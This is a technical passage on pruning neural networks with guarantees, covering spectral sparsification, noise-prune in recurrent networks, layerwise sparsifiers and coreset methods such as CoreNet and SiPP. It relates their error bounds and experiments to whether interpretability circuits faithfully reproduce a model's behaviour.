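The first row is the one that better edge weights can't fix, because the quadratic form doesn't determine a transformer's output. A definition of faithfulness could adopt the features in the other rows. The following definition is a proposal, not an established one.

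Choose a set of prompts $P$, a set $A$ of permitted ways to replace the removed signals, and an output quantity $m$, such as the gap between two logits. A circuit is a list of multipliers $z_{ji} \ge 0$, at most $k$ of them nonzero, and each node $i$ receives

$$\sum_j \big[\tilde{y}_j + z_{ji}(y_j - \tilde{y}_j)\big],$$

with the replacement signals $\tilde{y}_j$ chosen according to some $a$ in $A$. The circuit is *$\varepsilon$-faithful*, for an $\varepsilon$ below 1, if

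$$|m_z(p,a) - m(p)| \le \varepsilon\,|m(p)| \quad \text{for every } p \in P \text{ and } a \in A,$$

where $m(p)$ is the full model's value on prompt $p$ and $m_z(p,a)$ is the circuit's.

Ordinary circuits are the special case in which every multiplier is 0 or 1. Because the error is relative and $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the circuit must reproduce the model's wrong choices between the two answers as well as its right ones. The multipliers should be published with the circuit, because a value well above 1 suggests that the edge compensates for others that the search deleted.

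The definition is strictest on prompts where the model is nearly undecided. If the gap on some prompt is 0.01, the circuit must match it to within $0.01\varepsilon$, which may force the circuit to include many edges that hardly matter on other prompts. Allowing an error of $\varepsilon|m(p)| + \delta$ for some small $\delta$ would loosen this requirement, but the circuit could then give a different answer from the model whenever the model's gap is at most $\delta/(1-\varepsilon)$.

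The larger drawback is that the size guarantee no longer holds. No known theorem limits the number of edges that an $\varepsilon$-faithful circuit needs, so a researcher who fixes $k$ and $\varepsilon$ in advance may find that no circuit satisfies both.

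## Spectral sparsification applied to neural networks

Moore and Chaudhuri proved a limit on how many connections a faithful pruned version needs for a simple kind of *recurrent* neural network. In recurrent networks, neurons feed back into each other, so the network's state evolves over time instead of signals passing once through a stack of layers. A later study tested Moore and Chaudhuri's pruning rule on trained networks that the proof doesn't cover.

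### Where the theorem holds

The firing rates $x$ of the $n$ neurons in their model change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -Dx + Wx + b = Ax + b.$$

Here the entry $w_{ij}$ of $W$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $b$ is the external input. The diagonal matrix $D$ contains each neuron's *leak*, the rate at which its activity fades by itself. The proof assumes symmetry, meaning that $w_{ij} = w_{ji}$, and strong leaks, meaning that each neuron's leak is at least the total absolute weight of its connections (*diagonal dominance*).

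Connections can be negative, which would normally rule out a Laplacian, but the leak makes up for this. Let $B = -A$, let $s_{ij}$ be the sign of $w_{ij}$, and let $g_i \ge 0$ be the amount by which neuron $i$'s leak exceeds the total absolute weight of its connections. Then

$$x^{\top}Bx = \sum_{i<j} |w_{ij}|\,(x_i - s_{ij}x_j)^2 + \sum_i g_i x_i^2.$$

No term is negative, so nothing can cancel, and the sampling proof of Spielman and Srivastava carries over almost unchanged. The leverage score of a connection becomes

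$$\ell_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\big(B^{-1}_{ii} + B^{-1}_{jj} - 2s_{ij}B^{-1}_{ij}\big).$$

Computing this directly means inverting a matrix that describes the whole network. Moore and Chaudhuri wanted a rule that a brain could follow, using only information available at each synapse, and they found that random noise supplies the inverse. If independent white noise of variance $\sigma^2$ drives every neuron, the covariance matrix $C$ of the firing rates satisfies the Lyapunov equation

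$$AC + CA^{\top} = -\sigma^2 I.$$

For a symmetric $A$ the solution is $C = \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}B^{-1}$, so the leverage score of a connection depends only on its weight and the joint fluctuations of its two neurons. The resulting rule, *noise-prune*, keeps each connection with probability

$$p_{ij} = K|w_{ij}|\,(C_{ii} + C_{jj} - 2s_{ij}C_{ij}),$$

capped at 1, and divides the weight of each surviving connection by $p_{ij}$. The constant $K$ sets how many connections survive. For a positive connection, the expression in brackets is the variance of $x_i - x_j$. If two neurons fluctuate almost in step, they probably influence each other through many other routes, so the direct connection is easy to replace.

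The earlier graph of two 50-node clusters joined by a bridge of weight 0.5 shows how well this works. Its nodes are now neurons, and each neuron's leak exceeds its total connection weight by 0.001. With noise of variance 1, the difference between two neurons in the same cluster has a variance of 0.02, compared with about 0.95 for the two neurons joined by the bridge. The leverage scores are therefore about 0.04 for a connection within a cluster and 0.95 for the bridge, so noise-prune is far more likely to keep the bridge than any other connection.

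The bound of $4n\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ connections is useless for a graph as small as GPT-2 Small's but becomes informative for larger networks. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is 39% of all pairs for 512 neurons, but only 3%, or about 1.5 million connections, for 10,000 neurons.

### What preserving the spectrum implies

The spectral condition nearly preserves the eigenvalues of $B$, which are the rates at which the network's patterns of activity fade. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a pattern that fades with a time constant of 100 milliseconds in the original network corresponds to one with a time constant between 91 and 111 milliseconds in the pruned network. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a pattern whose rate is well separated from the others also stays nearly the same.

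The spectral condition also limits how much pruning can change the network's response to an input. Under a constant input $b$, the original network settles at $x = B^{-1}b$ and the pruned one at some other state $x'$. A short calculation from the spectral condition gives

$$(x'-x)^{\top}B(x'-x) \;\le\; \Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)^2 x^{\top}Bx \quad \text{for every } b.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the relative error is at most 11% for every input, when the size of a state is measured by $\sqrt{x^{\top}Bx}$. So for these networks, sparsification theory guarantees faithfulness for a stated quantity, with a bound on the worst-case relative error and a limit on the size of the sparsified network.

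However, the guarantee covers the network's overall response, not the individual signals inside it. Moore and Chaudhuri warn that multiplying $B$ and its sparse version by a vector with few nonzero entries can give quite different results. For example, if only one neuron is active, deleting connections removes most of its direct effects on other neurons, which a circuit researcher would want to trace.

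Moore and Chaudhuri extend the argument to *rectified-linear* networks, in which a neuron ignores its total input whenever that input is negative. At any moment, the neurons with positive input behave like a smaller linear network, whose matrix is made up of their rows and columns of $A$. The spectral condition holds for every vector, including those that are zero on all the other neurons, so it holds for each of these smaller networks with the same $\varepsilon$. This argument is less exact than the linear theorem because it assumes the same neurons are active in the original and pruned networks, although pruning could change the sign of a neuron's input. Also, neurons whose input has turned negative keep sending signals until their activity decays, and pruning preserves those signals only on average.

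Diagonal dominance is a severe restriction, and relaxing it weakens the guarantee. If adding $\gamma$ to every leak would make a network diagonally dominant, the error bound on $x^{\top}Bx$ gains an extra term, $\varepsilon\gamma\,x^{\top}x$. The extra term matters most for patterns that fade slowly, which a network might use as memory. For a pattern that fades at a rate of 0.1, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the lower bound on $x^{\top}B^{\text{sparse}}x$ is $0.09 - 0.1 = -0.01$. Because this bound is negative, the theorem no longer rules out that the pattern grows after pruning instead of fading.

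### Trained networks outside the theorem

Moore and Chaudhuri tested noise-prune only on random networks that performed no task. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) applied it to 24 trained networks, three for each of eight tasks. Neuroscientists use these tasks to study memory and decisions. In each task, the network receives stimuli and then, usually after a delay, produces a sequence of responses. Each network had 512 neurons and 261,632 connections.

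None of these networks meets the theorem's assumptions. Their connections are asymmetric, and each neuron applies a nonlinearity, tanh. The leak, which is 1 for every neuron, is also too weak, because the largest real part of any eigenvalue of $W$ averaged 1.09. No eigenvalue of a matrix can exceed its largest row sum of absolute weights, so in a typical network the absolute weights of at least one neuron's connections added up to more than its leak.

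Senthil and Chaudhuri removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one step, without retraining. They measured *task retention*, the pruned network's accuracy divided by the original's, and averaged it over the whole pruning range. Noise-prune scored 0.862, which was

- 0.174 higher than magnitude pruning, which keeps the largest weights,
- 0.063 higher than a recurrent version of Optimal Brain Surgeon, and
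- 0.769 higher than random pruning.

Optimal Brain Surgeon uses second derivatives to estimate which weights matter least and how to adjust the others to compensate for removing them. Senthil and Chaudhuri ran it in a single pass, so a slower version that recalculates these estimates after each removal might do better.

The table shows the performance retained at the higher pruning levels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the unpruned network. At pruning levels up to 30%, every method except random pruning retained over 96% of above-chance performance, so the averages mostly reflect results at higher levels.

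| Method | 50% removed | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-prune, amplification capped | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Noise-prune | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Sampling by magnitude, with reweighting | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Recurrent Optimal Brain Surgeon | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Highest noise-prune scores, no reweighting | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
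| Random pruning | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Task retention compares accuracies, so it can miss disagreements with the original network, just as a circuit's accuracy can. Many such disagreements were possible, since the unpruned networks' average accuracy on the eight tasks ranged from 58% to 89%.

### Reweighting matters more than the score

Noise-prune differs from magnitude pruning in scoring connections by their estimated leverage, and in sampling and reweighting them instead of keeping the top scorers unchanged. Senthil and Chaudhuri tested the two differences separately. Keeping the connections with the highest noise-prune scores, without sampling or reweighting, reduced average retention by 0.114. Retention was still 0.060 higher than with magnitude pruning, so the scores contain useful information.

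But sampling by magnitude and dividing each surviving weight by its sampling probability scored 0.856, almost the same as noise-prune. So once a method samples and reweights, the leverage score adds very little. This is somewhat surprising, because leverage is the part of the rule that comes from spectral theory, and dividing by the sampling probability is a general statistical technique.

Other forms of reweighting worked much worse:

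| Which connections survive | What multiplies their weights | Average retention |
|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude | Nothing | 0.689 |
| Largest magnitude | One factor that restores the total absolute weight | 0.352 |
| Largest magnitude | One factor, 1 / fraction kept | 0.081 |
| Sampled by noise-prune | $1/p_{ij}$ for each connection | 0.862 |
| Sampled by noise-prune | One factor that restores the total absolute weight | 0.302 |
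| Sampled by noise-prune | One factor, 1 / fraction kept | 0.092 |
| Uniformly random | Nothing | 0.093 |
| Uniformly random | One factor, 1 / fraction kept | 0.645 |
| Sampled with noise-prune's probabilities, shuffled | $1/p_{ij}$ for each connection | 0.342 |

Multiplying every surviving weight by the same factor made magnitude pruning much worse, but it raised random pruning from 0.093 to 0.645. Sampling theory explains both results. Under uniform random pruning, every connection has the same chance of surviving, and the factor is exactly the reciprocal of that chance. Magnitude pruning always keeps the strongest connections, so their weights shouldn't be increased. Restoring each neuron's total incoming or outgoing weight separately didn't help either, with scores of 0.351 and 0.358.

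The shuffled probabilities also get each weight right on average, yet they scored only 0.342, so this property isn't enough. The sampling proof also requires that no surviving connection has too much influence. Shuffling violates this requirement because a strong connection can receive a low probability and, if it survives, a huge multiplier. Sampling by magnitude prevents this, since every surviving connection with a probability below 1 has a weight of exactly $\pm 1/K$.

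When noise-prune removed 70% of the connections, the median surviving weight grew by a factor of 2.3, but the largest factor in each network averaged 872. Capping the factor at 3.7 increased average retention by 0.027 and improved retention on seven of the eight tasks. Senthil and Chaudhuri chose this cap using the same networks they tested it on, which could make it look slightly better than it is. But every cap they tried from about 3 to 19 gave better retention than leaving the factor uncapped, while a cap of 1.6 cut retention by more than half at the higher pruning levels.

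The cap probably helps because Senthil and Chaudhuri left each neuron's leak unchanged, whereas the original theorem adjusts it to match the neuron's new total connection weight. If noise-prune makes a connection 872 times stronger, that adjustment increases the leaks at both ends and keeps the network stable. Without it, at 80% removal, the largest real part of the eigenvalues of $W$ rose from 1.09 to about 2.09, or to about 1.64 with the cap. Noise-prune therefore failed to preserve the spectrum, the one thing the theorem would have guaranteed, but still preserved task performance better than its competitors did. This result is evidence for sampling and reweighting, but little evidence that preserving the spectrum preserves the computation.

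These experiments suggest that circuit searches would benefit from being able to strengthen edges, although nobody seems to have tested this on a transformer circuit. But reweighting would make circuits harder to interpret. As Senthil and Chaudhuri explain, when many redundant connections work together, noise-prune keeps a few and makes them much stronger. Chance partly determines which ones survive, so a researcher who read the pruned network as a diagram of the mechanism would overestimate the role of the surviving connections in the original network.

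### Sparsifying a feedforward network layer by layer

Laenen applies spectral sparsification to feedforward image classifiers. Laenen treats each layer as an undirected bipartite graph, with inputs on one side, outputs on the other, and an edge for each weight. Each edge's value is an importance score, such as the weight's absolute value or its estimated effect on the loss. Laenen then samples each layer's edges by leverage score.

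Leverage scores are expensive to compute for a whole network at once, so Laenen proved that sparsifying the layers separately is enough. Suppose the network's graph $G$ consists of the layer graphs $G_1, \dots, G_m$, and each $H_i$ is a spectral sparsifier of $G_i$ with error $\varepsilon$. Then the union $H$ of the $H_i$ is a spectral sparsifier of $G$ with the same $\varepsilon$. The proof uses the fact that every edge belongs to exactly one layer, so the quadratic form of the whole graph is the sum of the layers' forms. If $x_i$ is the part of $x$ on the nodes of layer $i$, then

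$$x^{\top}L_Hx = \sum_i x_i^{\top}L_{H_i}x_i \le (1+\varepsilon)\sum_i x_i^{\top}L_{G_i}x_i = (1+\varepsilon)\,x^{\top}L_Gx,$$

and the lower bound follows in the same way.

Laenen calls layerwise and global sparsification equivalent, but the lemma proves only one direction, and the converse is false. Suppose one input connects to two hidden neurons, and both connect to one output, with all four edges of weight 1. The whole graph is a square, so each edge has a leverage score of 3/4, and deleting one leaves a sparsifier with $\varepsilon = 0.75$. But deleting an edge between the input and a hidden neuron isolates that neuron in the first layer's graph, which violates the condition for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. The whole graph stays connected only through a path that runs forward to the output and then backward to the hidden neuron. No signal can take that path in a feedforward network, so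 the layerwise method is arguably better.

The error doesn't grow with the number of layers because the lemma only adds up edge scores. It doesn't track signals through the network, where an error in one layer's activity normally affects later layers. A neuron that computes $a + b$ and one that computes $a - b$ have weights with the same absolute values, so with magnitude scores their graphs are identical, and each is a perfect sparsifier of the other. Preserving the graph therefore cannot guarantee that the network still computes the same function.

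Laenen's procedure uses only the *mask*, the list of surviving connections, and discards the new edge weights that the sparsifier calculates. It then resets the surviving connections to their initial values and trains the network again. The procedure isn't meant to preserve the network's function, so the experiments test whether the mask is a good starting point for training.

By that standard the method did fairly well. It usually gave higher accuracy than keeping the top-scoring weights in each layer, especially when few weights remained, although keeping the top scorers was better on the Tiny ImageNet dataset at the most extreme pruning levels. In one network that Laenen pruned after training, keeping the largest weights nearly disconnected a late layer and ruined the accuracy, while sampling by leverage kept the layer connected. The comparison between layerwise and global sparsification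 came out as follows, with the accuracies measured after retraining:

| Network and dataset | Weights kept | Layerwise accuracy | Global accuracy | Layerwise time | Global time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 59.8% | 59.6% | 321 s | 4,321 s |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 61 s | 1,620 s |

Even the guarantee about the graph doesn't apply at these pruning levels. To reach any desired number of edges, Laenen changes the sampling probability from $5\ln n\,\ell_e/\varepsilon^2$ to $5\ln n\,\ell_e\,\varepsilon$, and acknowledges that this affects the theorem. The widest layers of VGG-16 have 5,120 nodes and about 2.4 million edges in this encoding. The original formula would keep about 9% of those edges even at $\varepsilon = 1$, where the lower bound in the spectral condition is trivially satisfied.

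### Connectivity as a predictor of accuracy

Other researchers have used graph theory to predict which masks will train well, mostly by looking for *expanders*, graphs that are sparse but have no bottlenecks. In the strictest kind, a *Ramanujan graph*, every node has $d$ edges and every eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, except the trivial ones of size $d$, has an absolute value of at most $2\sqrt{d-1}$. Researchers score a mask by its *Ramanujan gap*, the amount by which its largest nontrivial eigenvalue falls below this limit.

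This approach is closely related to sparsification, because a Ramanujan graph with suitably reweighted edges is a spectral sparsifier of a complete graph with $\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{d-1}/d$, or about 0.2 for $d = 100$. The gap therefore measures how well a mask approximates a fully connected layer with equal weights, and doesn't depend on what the original network had learned.

Earlier studies had linked good masks to wide Ramanujan gaps. *Don't Just Prune by Magnitude! Your Mask Topology is Another Secret Weapon* (Hoang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite for networks with 99% of their weights removed. As a training method repeatedly revised the mask, accuracy increased while the gap narrowed. The correlation between accuracy and the gap was −0.85 for two networks on CIFAR-100. A variant of the gap that averages over parts of each layer increased with accuracy.

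They then combined four measures, two of which use the weights as well as the mask, and calculated how far each network had moved from its starting point. This distance correlated with accuracy at between 0.71 and 0.99. But the networks were snapshots from successive stages of training, so anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. When Hoang and colleagues used the distance to choose among up to 1,000 candidate masks before training, the average gain for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was only about 0.3 percentage points with three of the four mask generators.

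A larger comparison casts more doubt on these measures. Cunegatti, Farina and colleagues trained 1,260 sparse image classifiers for *Understanding Sparse Neural Networks from their Topology via Multipartite Graph Representations* (2023), using seven pruning methods, four architectures, three datasets and five pruning levels. They found that the Ramanujan measures closely track the fraction of weights left in each layer, which is much easier to calculate. That fraction ranked pruning methods by accuracy better than all the Ramanujan measures on two architectures, but a weighted version of the gap did better on the two ResNets.

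Cunegatti and colleagues also tested how well graph measures predict the accuracy a network loses through pruning. They compared the usual layer graphs, which don't account for the size of the input image, with their own graph, which has a node for every value in every layer's input and joins the layers together. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy loss each kind of graph explained (adjusted $R^2$) among networks with the same fraction of weights removed.

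| Graph | 60% removed | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer graphs, one node per kernel entry | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Layer graphs, one node per channel | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Whole-network graph that accounts for input size | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The first row uses the same encoding of convolutional layers as Laenen. In that encoding, one layer's outputs don't correspond one to one with the next layer's inputs, so the layer graphs don't join into a single network. Laenen's lemma assumes fully connected layers, where this problem doesn't arise.

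The whole-network graph does much better, perhaps partly because it allows six additional measures. It still leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, and it depends only on the dimensions of the images, not on what they show. Its most useful measures at high pruning levels include simple counts, such as the number of nodes with no incoming or no outgoing connections. The measures of expansion correlated only weakly with accuracy loss once the fraction of weights removed was fixed.

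## Bounds on the output of a pruned feedforward network

Preserving a network's graph does not preserve its output, because the Laplacian contains neither the signs of the weights nor the signals on the edges. Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Dependent Coresets for Compressing Neural Networks with Applications to Generalization Bounds*, apply the idea behind leverage sampling to the signals instead. Their algorithm, CoreNet, samples edges by importance and strengthens the ones it keeps, and it comes with a bound on the error in the network's output. (A *coreset* is a small reweighted subset of a collection that gives nearly the same totals as the whole.)

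CoreNet works on fully connected networks of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes the sum $z = \sum_j w_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the previous layer and $w_j$ is the weight of the edge from that neuron. It outputs $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise.

### Sampling edges by their largest share

CoreNet prunes the incoming edges of each neuron as follows:

1. Run the network on a small random sample of inputs and record all the activations.
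2. Separate the neuron's positive edges from its negative ones, and treat each group on its own.
3. Give each edge in a group a *sensitivity*, the largest share of the group's total that it supplies on any sampled input: $$s_j = \max_{x} \frac{w_j\,a_j(x)}{\sum_k w_k\,a_k(x)}.$$
4. Draw $m$ edges with replacement, with probabilities $q_j = s_j/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the group's sensitivities.
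5. Each time an edge comes up, add $w_j/(m q_j)$ to its new weight. Remove the edges that never come up.

An edge's sensitivity, like its leverage score, is its largest share of a total, but the maximum for sensitivity is over only the sampled inputs instead of all vectors.

The proof also resembles the one for leverage sampling. No single draw can contribute much more than $S/m$ of the group's total, so by Bernstein's inequality, a number of draws proportional to $S/\varepsilon^2$ keeps that total within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ with high probability. $S$ can't exceed the number of sampled inputs, which grows only logarithmically with the size of the network. So a neuron with 10,000 incoming edges may need only slightly more draws than one with 1,000.

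These bounds depend on the sample revealing which edges matter. Baykal and colleagues assume that every edge comes within a constant factor $K$ of its highest possible share on at least a fraction $1 - e^{-1/K'}$ of inputs, and they make the sample size proportional to $K'$. An edge that carries a signal on only one input in 1,000 requires a $K'$ of about 1,000. If the sample is too small to include such an input, the edge gets a sensitivity of zero and CoreNet removes it. An auditor looking for rare failures would probably want to keep such an edge.

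### The cancellation ratio

Let $z^+$ be the total from a neuron's positive edges and $z^-$ the size of the total from its negative ones, so that $z = z^+ - z^-$. If sampling preserves each of them to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$, the error in $z$ can be as large as $\varepsilon(z^+ + z^-)$. Relative to $z$, the error is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ times the *cancellation ratio*

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\sum_j |w_j\,a_j(x)|}{\big|\sum_j w_j\,a_j(x)\big|} = \frac{z^+ + z^-}{|z|}.$$

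Suppose $z^+ = 6$ and $z^- = 5$, so that $z = 1$ and the ratio is 11. Errors of 10% in the two totals could put $z$ anywhere from $-0.1$ to $2.1$, and the neuron switches off at the lower end. To keep $z$ within 10%, each total must be within about 0.9%, which takes 121 times as many draws.

The errors then build up from layer to layer. If the activations entering a layer already have a relative error of $e$, and sampling that layer's edges adds $\varepsilon$, the sums that come out can be wrong by about $\Delta(e + \varepsilon)$. The ReLU doesn't make this worse. As long as the relative error is below 1, $z$ keeps its sign, so every neuron stays on or off as it was in the original network. (Moore and Chaudhuri had to assume this when they extended their theorem to rectified-linear networks.) But an error in the first layer gets multiplied by the cancellation ratio of every layer up to the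 output. In a network with $d$ layers of weights, CoreNet therefore gives layer $\ell$ an error allowance of only

$$\varepsilon_\ell = \frac{\varepsilon}{2d\,\prod_{k=\ell}^{d} \hat\Delta_k},$$

where $\hat\Delta_k$ is an estimated upper limit on the ratio in layer $k$. The number of draws grows with the square of the product. With five layers and a ratio of 3 in each, the cost is as follows:

| Layer of weights | Product of the ratios from there to the output | Draws needed, compared with no cancellation |
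|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 | 59,049 times as many |
| 2 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 4 | 9 | 81 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |

When the contributions to a neuron sum to zero, the ratio is infinite, and a relative guarantee requires the pruned sum to be exactly zero too. Reweighting the remaining edges could achieve this for one input, but not for a whole range of inputs. Suppose the activations can vary freely around a point where $\sum_j w_j a_j = 0$. The nearby activations that also give zero form a patch of a hyperplane, and only multiples of $w$ give zero on the whole patch. The neuron must therefore keep all its original edges to meet the guarantee near that point.

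CoreNet avoids this case by making the strong assumption that high ratios are exponentially rare. Suppose a neuron's absolute contributions always add up to 1 and $z$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-1$ and 1. The ratio then exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t$, and its average is infinite. In a network of 1,000 independent neurons like this, 63% of inputs would give at least one neuron a ratio above 1,000. Something similar happens whenever $z$ has a positive probability density at zero, as is likely for a neuron that is on for some inputs and off for others.

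The proof requires a bound on the relative error of every neuron. This is stricter than necessary to preserve the output, because a neuron whose sum is close to zero usually has little effect on the layers above it.

### What the theorem guarantees, and what CoreNet achieved

Under these assumptions, Baykal and colleagues prove that on a random input, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every output of the pruned network is within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the original. The number of remaining edges is at most

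$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} \sum_{i} \left( \left\lceil \frac{32\,d^2\,\big(\prod_{k=\ell}^{d}\hat\Delta_k\big)^2\, S_i^{\ell}\, K \ln(8\eta/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil + 1 \right),$$

where $i$ runs over the neurons in each layer, $S_i^\ell$ is the sum of the sensitivities of neuron $i$'s incoming edges, and $\eta$ is the total number of neurons, not counting the inputs.

This is a "for each" guarantee, which applies to an input drawn independently of the pruning. Extending it to a list of $n$ random inputs increases the number of edges only logarithmically.

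The theorem bounds the error in each logit, not in the gap between two logits. If the top logits are 10 and 9, an error of 10% in each could change them to 9 and 9.9, which would reverse the answer. The gap could be treated as an extra output neuron whose weights are the differences between the two logits' weights. The guarantee would then preserve the choice between the two answers, but this neuron would probably have a high cancellation ratio.

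For networks of ordinary size, the bound on the number of edges is too large to be useful. Each $\hat\Delta_k$ is a measured average plus a safety margin $\kappa$ for inputs outside the sample. For a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 200 neurons and 10 outputs, and with $\delta = 0.1$, the formula in CoreNet gives $\kappa \approx 192$. The theorem then requires over 200 million draws at each output neuron, which has 200 incoming edges. Even without the margin or any cancellation, it would require over 5,500 draws. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that CoreNet can remove any edges from these neurons.

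Baykal and colleagues tested CoreNet, without retraining, on networks with two to five hidden layers. It reduced networks that recognize handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (FashionMNIST) to about 15% of their original size without a significant loss of accuracy. It could only reduce networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, to about 50%, and those networks were poor even before pruning, at about 45% accuracy. In all the experiments, CoreNet did better than both uniform sampling and sampling by the size of the weights.

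Retraining erased this advantage. On MNIST, deleting the smallest weights and retraining recovered the original accuracy with 5.8% of the parameters, while an enhanced version of CoreNet lost one percentage point at the same size. On CIFAR-10, with 3% of the parameters, the enhanced version lost 9.5 points, while deleting the smallest weights lost no accuracy. Retraining doesn't help circuit researchers, though, because a retrained subgraph is no longer part of the original model.

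### Deleting edges without strengthening the rest

Circuit searches don't strengthen the edges they keep, so a bound without reweighting would be closer to what they need. Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (2019), in *SiPPing Neural Networks*, prove one as part of a successor to CoreNet called SiPP. For a neuron whose weights and incoming activations are all nonnegative, deleting any set $R$ of incoming edges gives, with high probability,

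$$|\hat z - z| \le \Big(C \sum_{j \in R} s_j\Big)\, z,$$

where $C$ is a constant that allows for inputs outside the sample. The proof takes two lines. The error is the sum of the deleted contributions, and each of those is at most $C s_j z$.

The bound is only useful if a few edges supply nearly all of the neuron's input, just as an unweighted spectral sparsifier must keep nearly all of a graph's total weight. If 1,000 edges always contribute equally, deleting half of them loses half of $z$. Sampling with reweighting would reproduce $z$ exactly, because every draw contributes the same amount. But if a few edges dominate, sampling adds random error for no benefit. SiPP can therefore calculate both bounds for each neuron and use the method with the smaller bound.

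For a whole network, SiPP's bound on the relative error is a sum over layers. Each layer's term includes a "sign complexity", which accounts for cancellation, and a condition number, which bounds how much a relative error in that layer can grow by the time it reaches the output. SiPP also handles convolutional and recurrent layers. When Baykal and colleagues repeatedly pruned and retrained image classifiers, SiPP did about as well as deleting the smallest weights.

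### Bounds that cover every input

CoreNet and SiPP measure importance on sampled data, so their guarantees hold only for inputs from the same distribution. In *Data-Independent Neural Pruning via Coresets*, Mussay, Braverman and colleagues (2019) looked for a guarantee that covers every input up to a given length, including adversarial ones. Their method removes whole neurons and changes the outgoing weights of the remaining ones.

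A relative guarantee of this kind is provably impossible for ReLU networks, even if all the outgoing weights are positive and nothing cancels. The proof constructs a layer in which every neuron has some input that activates it alone. On that input, deleting the neuron reduces the layer's total from a positive number to zero. Increasing the outgoing weights of the other neurons can't help, because those neurons all output zero. The only coreset is therefore the full layer, just as a graph sparsifier must keep an edge that is the only connection between two clusters.

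An absolute error bound avoids this problem, since a neuron that is active alone may still contribute very little. Let $p$ be a neuron's vector of incoming weights, $w(p) \ge 0$ its outgoing weight and $\phi$ the activation function. If inputs have length at most $\beta$, the neuron's output is at most $\phi(\beta\|p\|)$. Mussay and colleagues sample neurons in proportion to $w(p)\,\phi(\beta\|p\|)$, the most that each could ever contribute, and reweight them as usual. With high probability, the new weights $u(p)$ then satisfy

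$$\Big|\sum_{p} w(p)\,\phi(p^{\top}x) - \sum_{p \text{ kept}} u(p)\,\phi(p^{\top}x)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x\| \le \beta.$$

They extend this "for all" guarantee to negative weights, and to a single set of neurons that serves every neuron in the next layer.

According to the theorem, the number of draws is roughly proportional to $t/\varepsilon^2$ and to the dimension of the input, where $t$ is the sum of the largest possible contributions. A factor of $t$ seems to be missing, because multiplying all the outgoing weights and $\varepsilon$ by 10 leaves the problem unchanged but cuts the stated bound to about a tenth. A standard calculation for a single input gives $t^2/\varepsilon^2$. Covering the worst case also takes many draws, because $t$ is calculated as if every neuron reached its maximum, which real inputs may never cause.

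Mussay and colleagues removed about 90% of the parameters of a small MNIST network, and its error rate fell slightly, from 2.16% to 2.03%. They removed about 75% of the parameters in the fully connected layers of VGG-16, a larger image classifier, with a similar result. However, they fine-tuned both networks after pruning, and the guarantee covers only the weights before fine-tuning and only one layer at a time.

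*Data-Independent Structured Pruning of Neural Networks via Coresets* (Mussay, Feldman and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on convolutional networks, overstates the guarantee when it describes the method as certain to maintain accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. An absolute error of $\varepsilon$ can still change the predicted class when two classes have nearly equal scores.

An absolute bound is enough for inputs that the model classifies by a wide margin. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example. Suppose a linear classifier has a weight vector $c$ of length 1, and its output on an input of length 1 is at least $\gamma$ away from zero. Pruning keeps each weight $c_i$ with probability $8c_i^2/\gamma^2$ (capped at 1) and divides each kept weight by that probability. On average, at most $8/\gamma^2$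 weights remain, which is 800 for $\gamma = 0.1$, even if the classifier started with a million. The variance of the output is at most $\gamma^2/8$, so by Chebyshev's inequality the pruned classifier gives the original answer with probability at least 7/8, which is again a "for each" guarantee.

### Errors that fade with depth

The products of cancellation ratios in CoreNet describe the worst case, in which every layer amplifies earlier errors as much as it can. But Arora, Ge and colleagues found that errors shrank when they added random noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was 10% as large as the signal, and the relative error fell rapidly as the noise passed through the later layers.

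Their explanation is that a trained layer amplifies some directions much more than others. The signal lies mostly along the amplified directions, while random noise spreads over all of them. They measure this with the *layer cushion* $\mu_i$, the largest number for which

$$\mu_i\,\|A_i\|_F\,\|a\| \le \|A_i a\|$$

on every training input. Here $A_i$ is the layer's weight matrix, $a$ is the vector of activations entering it, and $\|A_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The larger the cushion, the more the layer favors the signal over noise. An *interlayer cushion* $\mu_{i\to}$ does the same for the stretches of network from layer $i$ to each later layer.

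They then compress each weight matrix by random projection, which stores a few random combinations of its entries. If the network responds almost linearly to the resulting errors, a compressed version with

$$\frac{72\,c^2 d^2 \ln(mdh/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}$$

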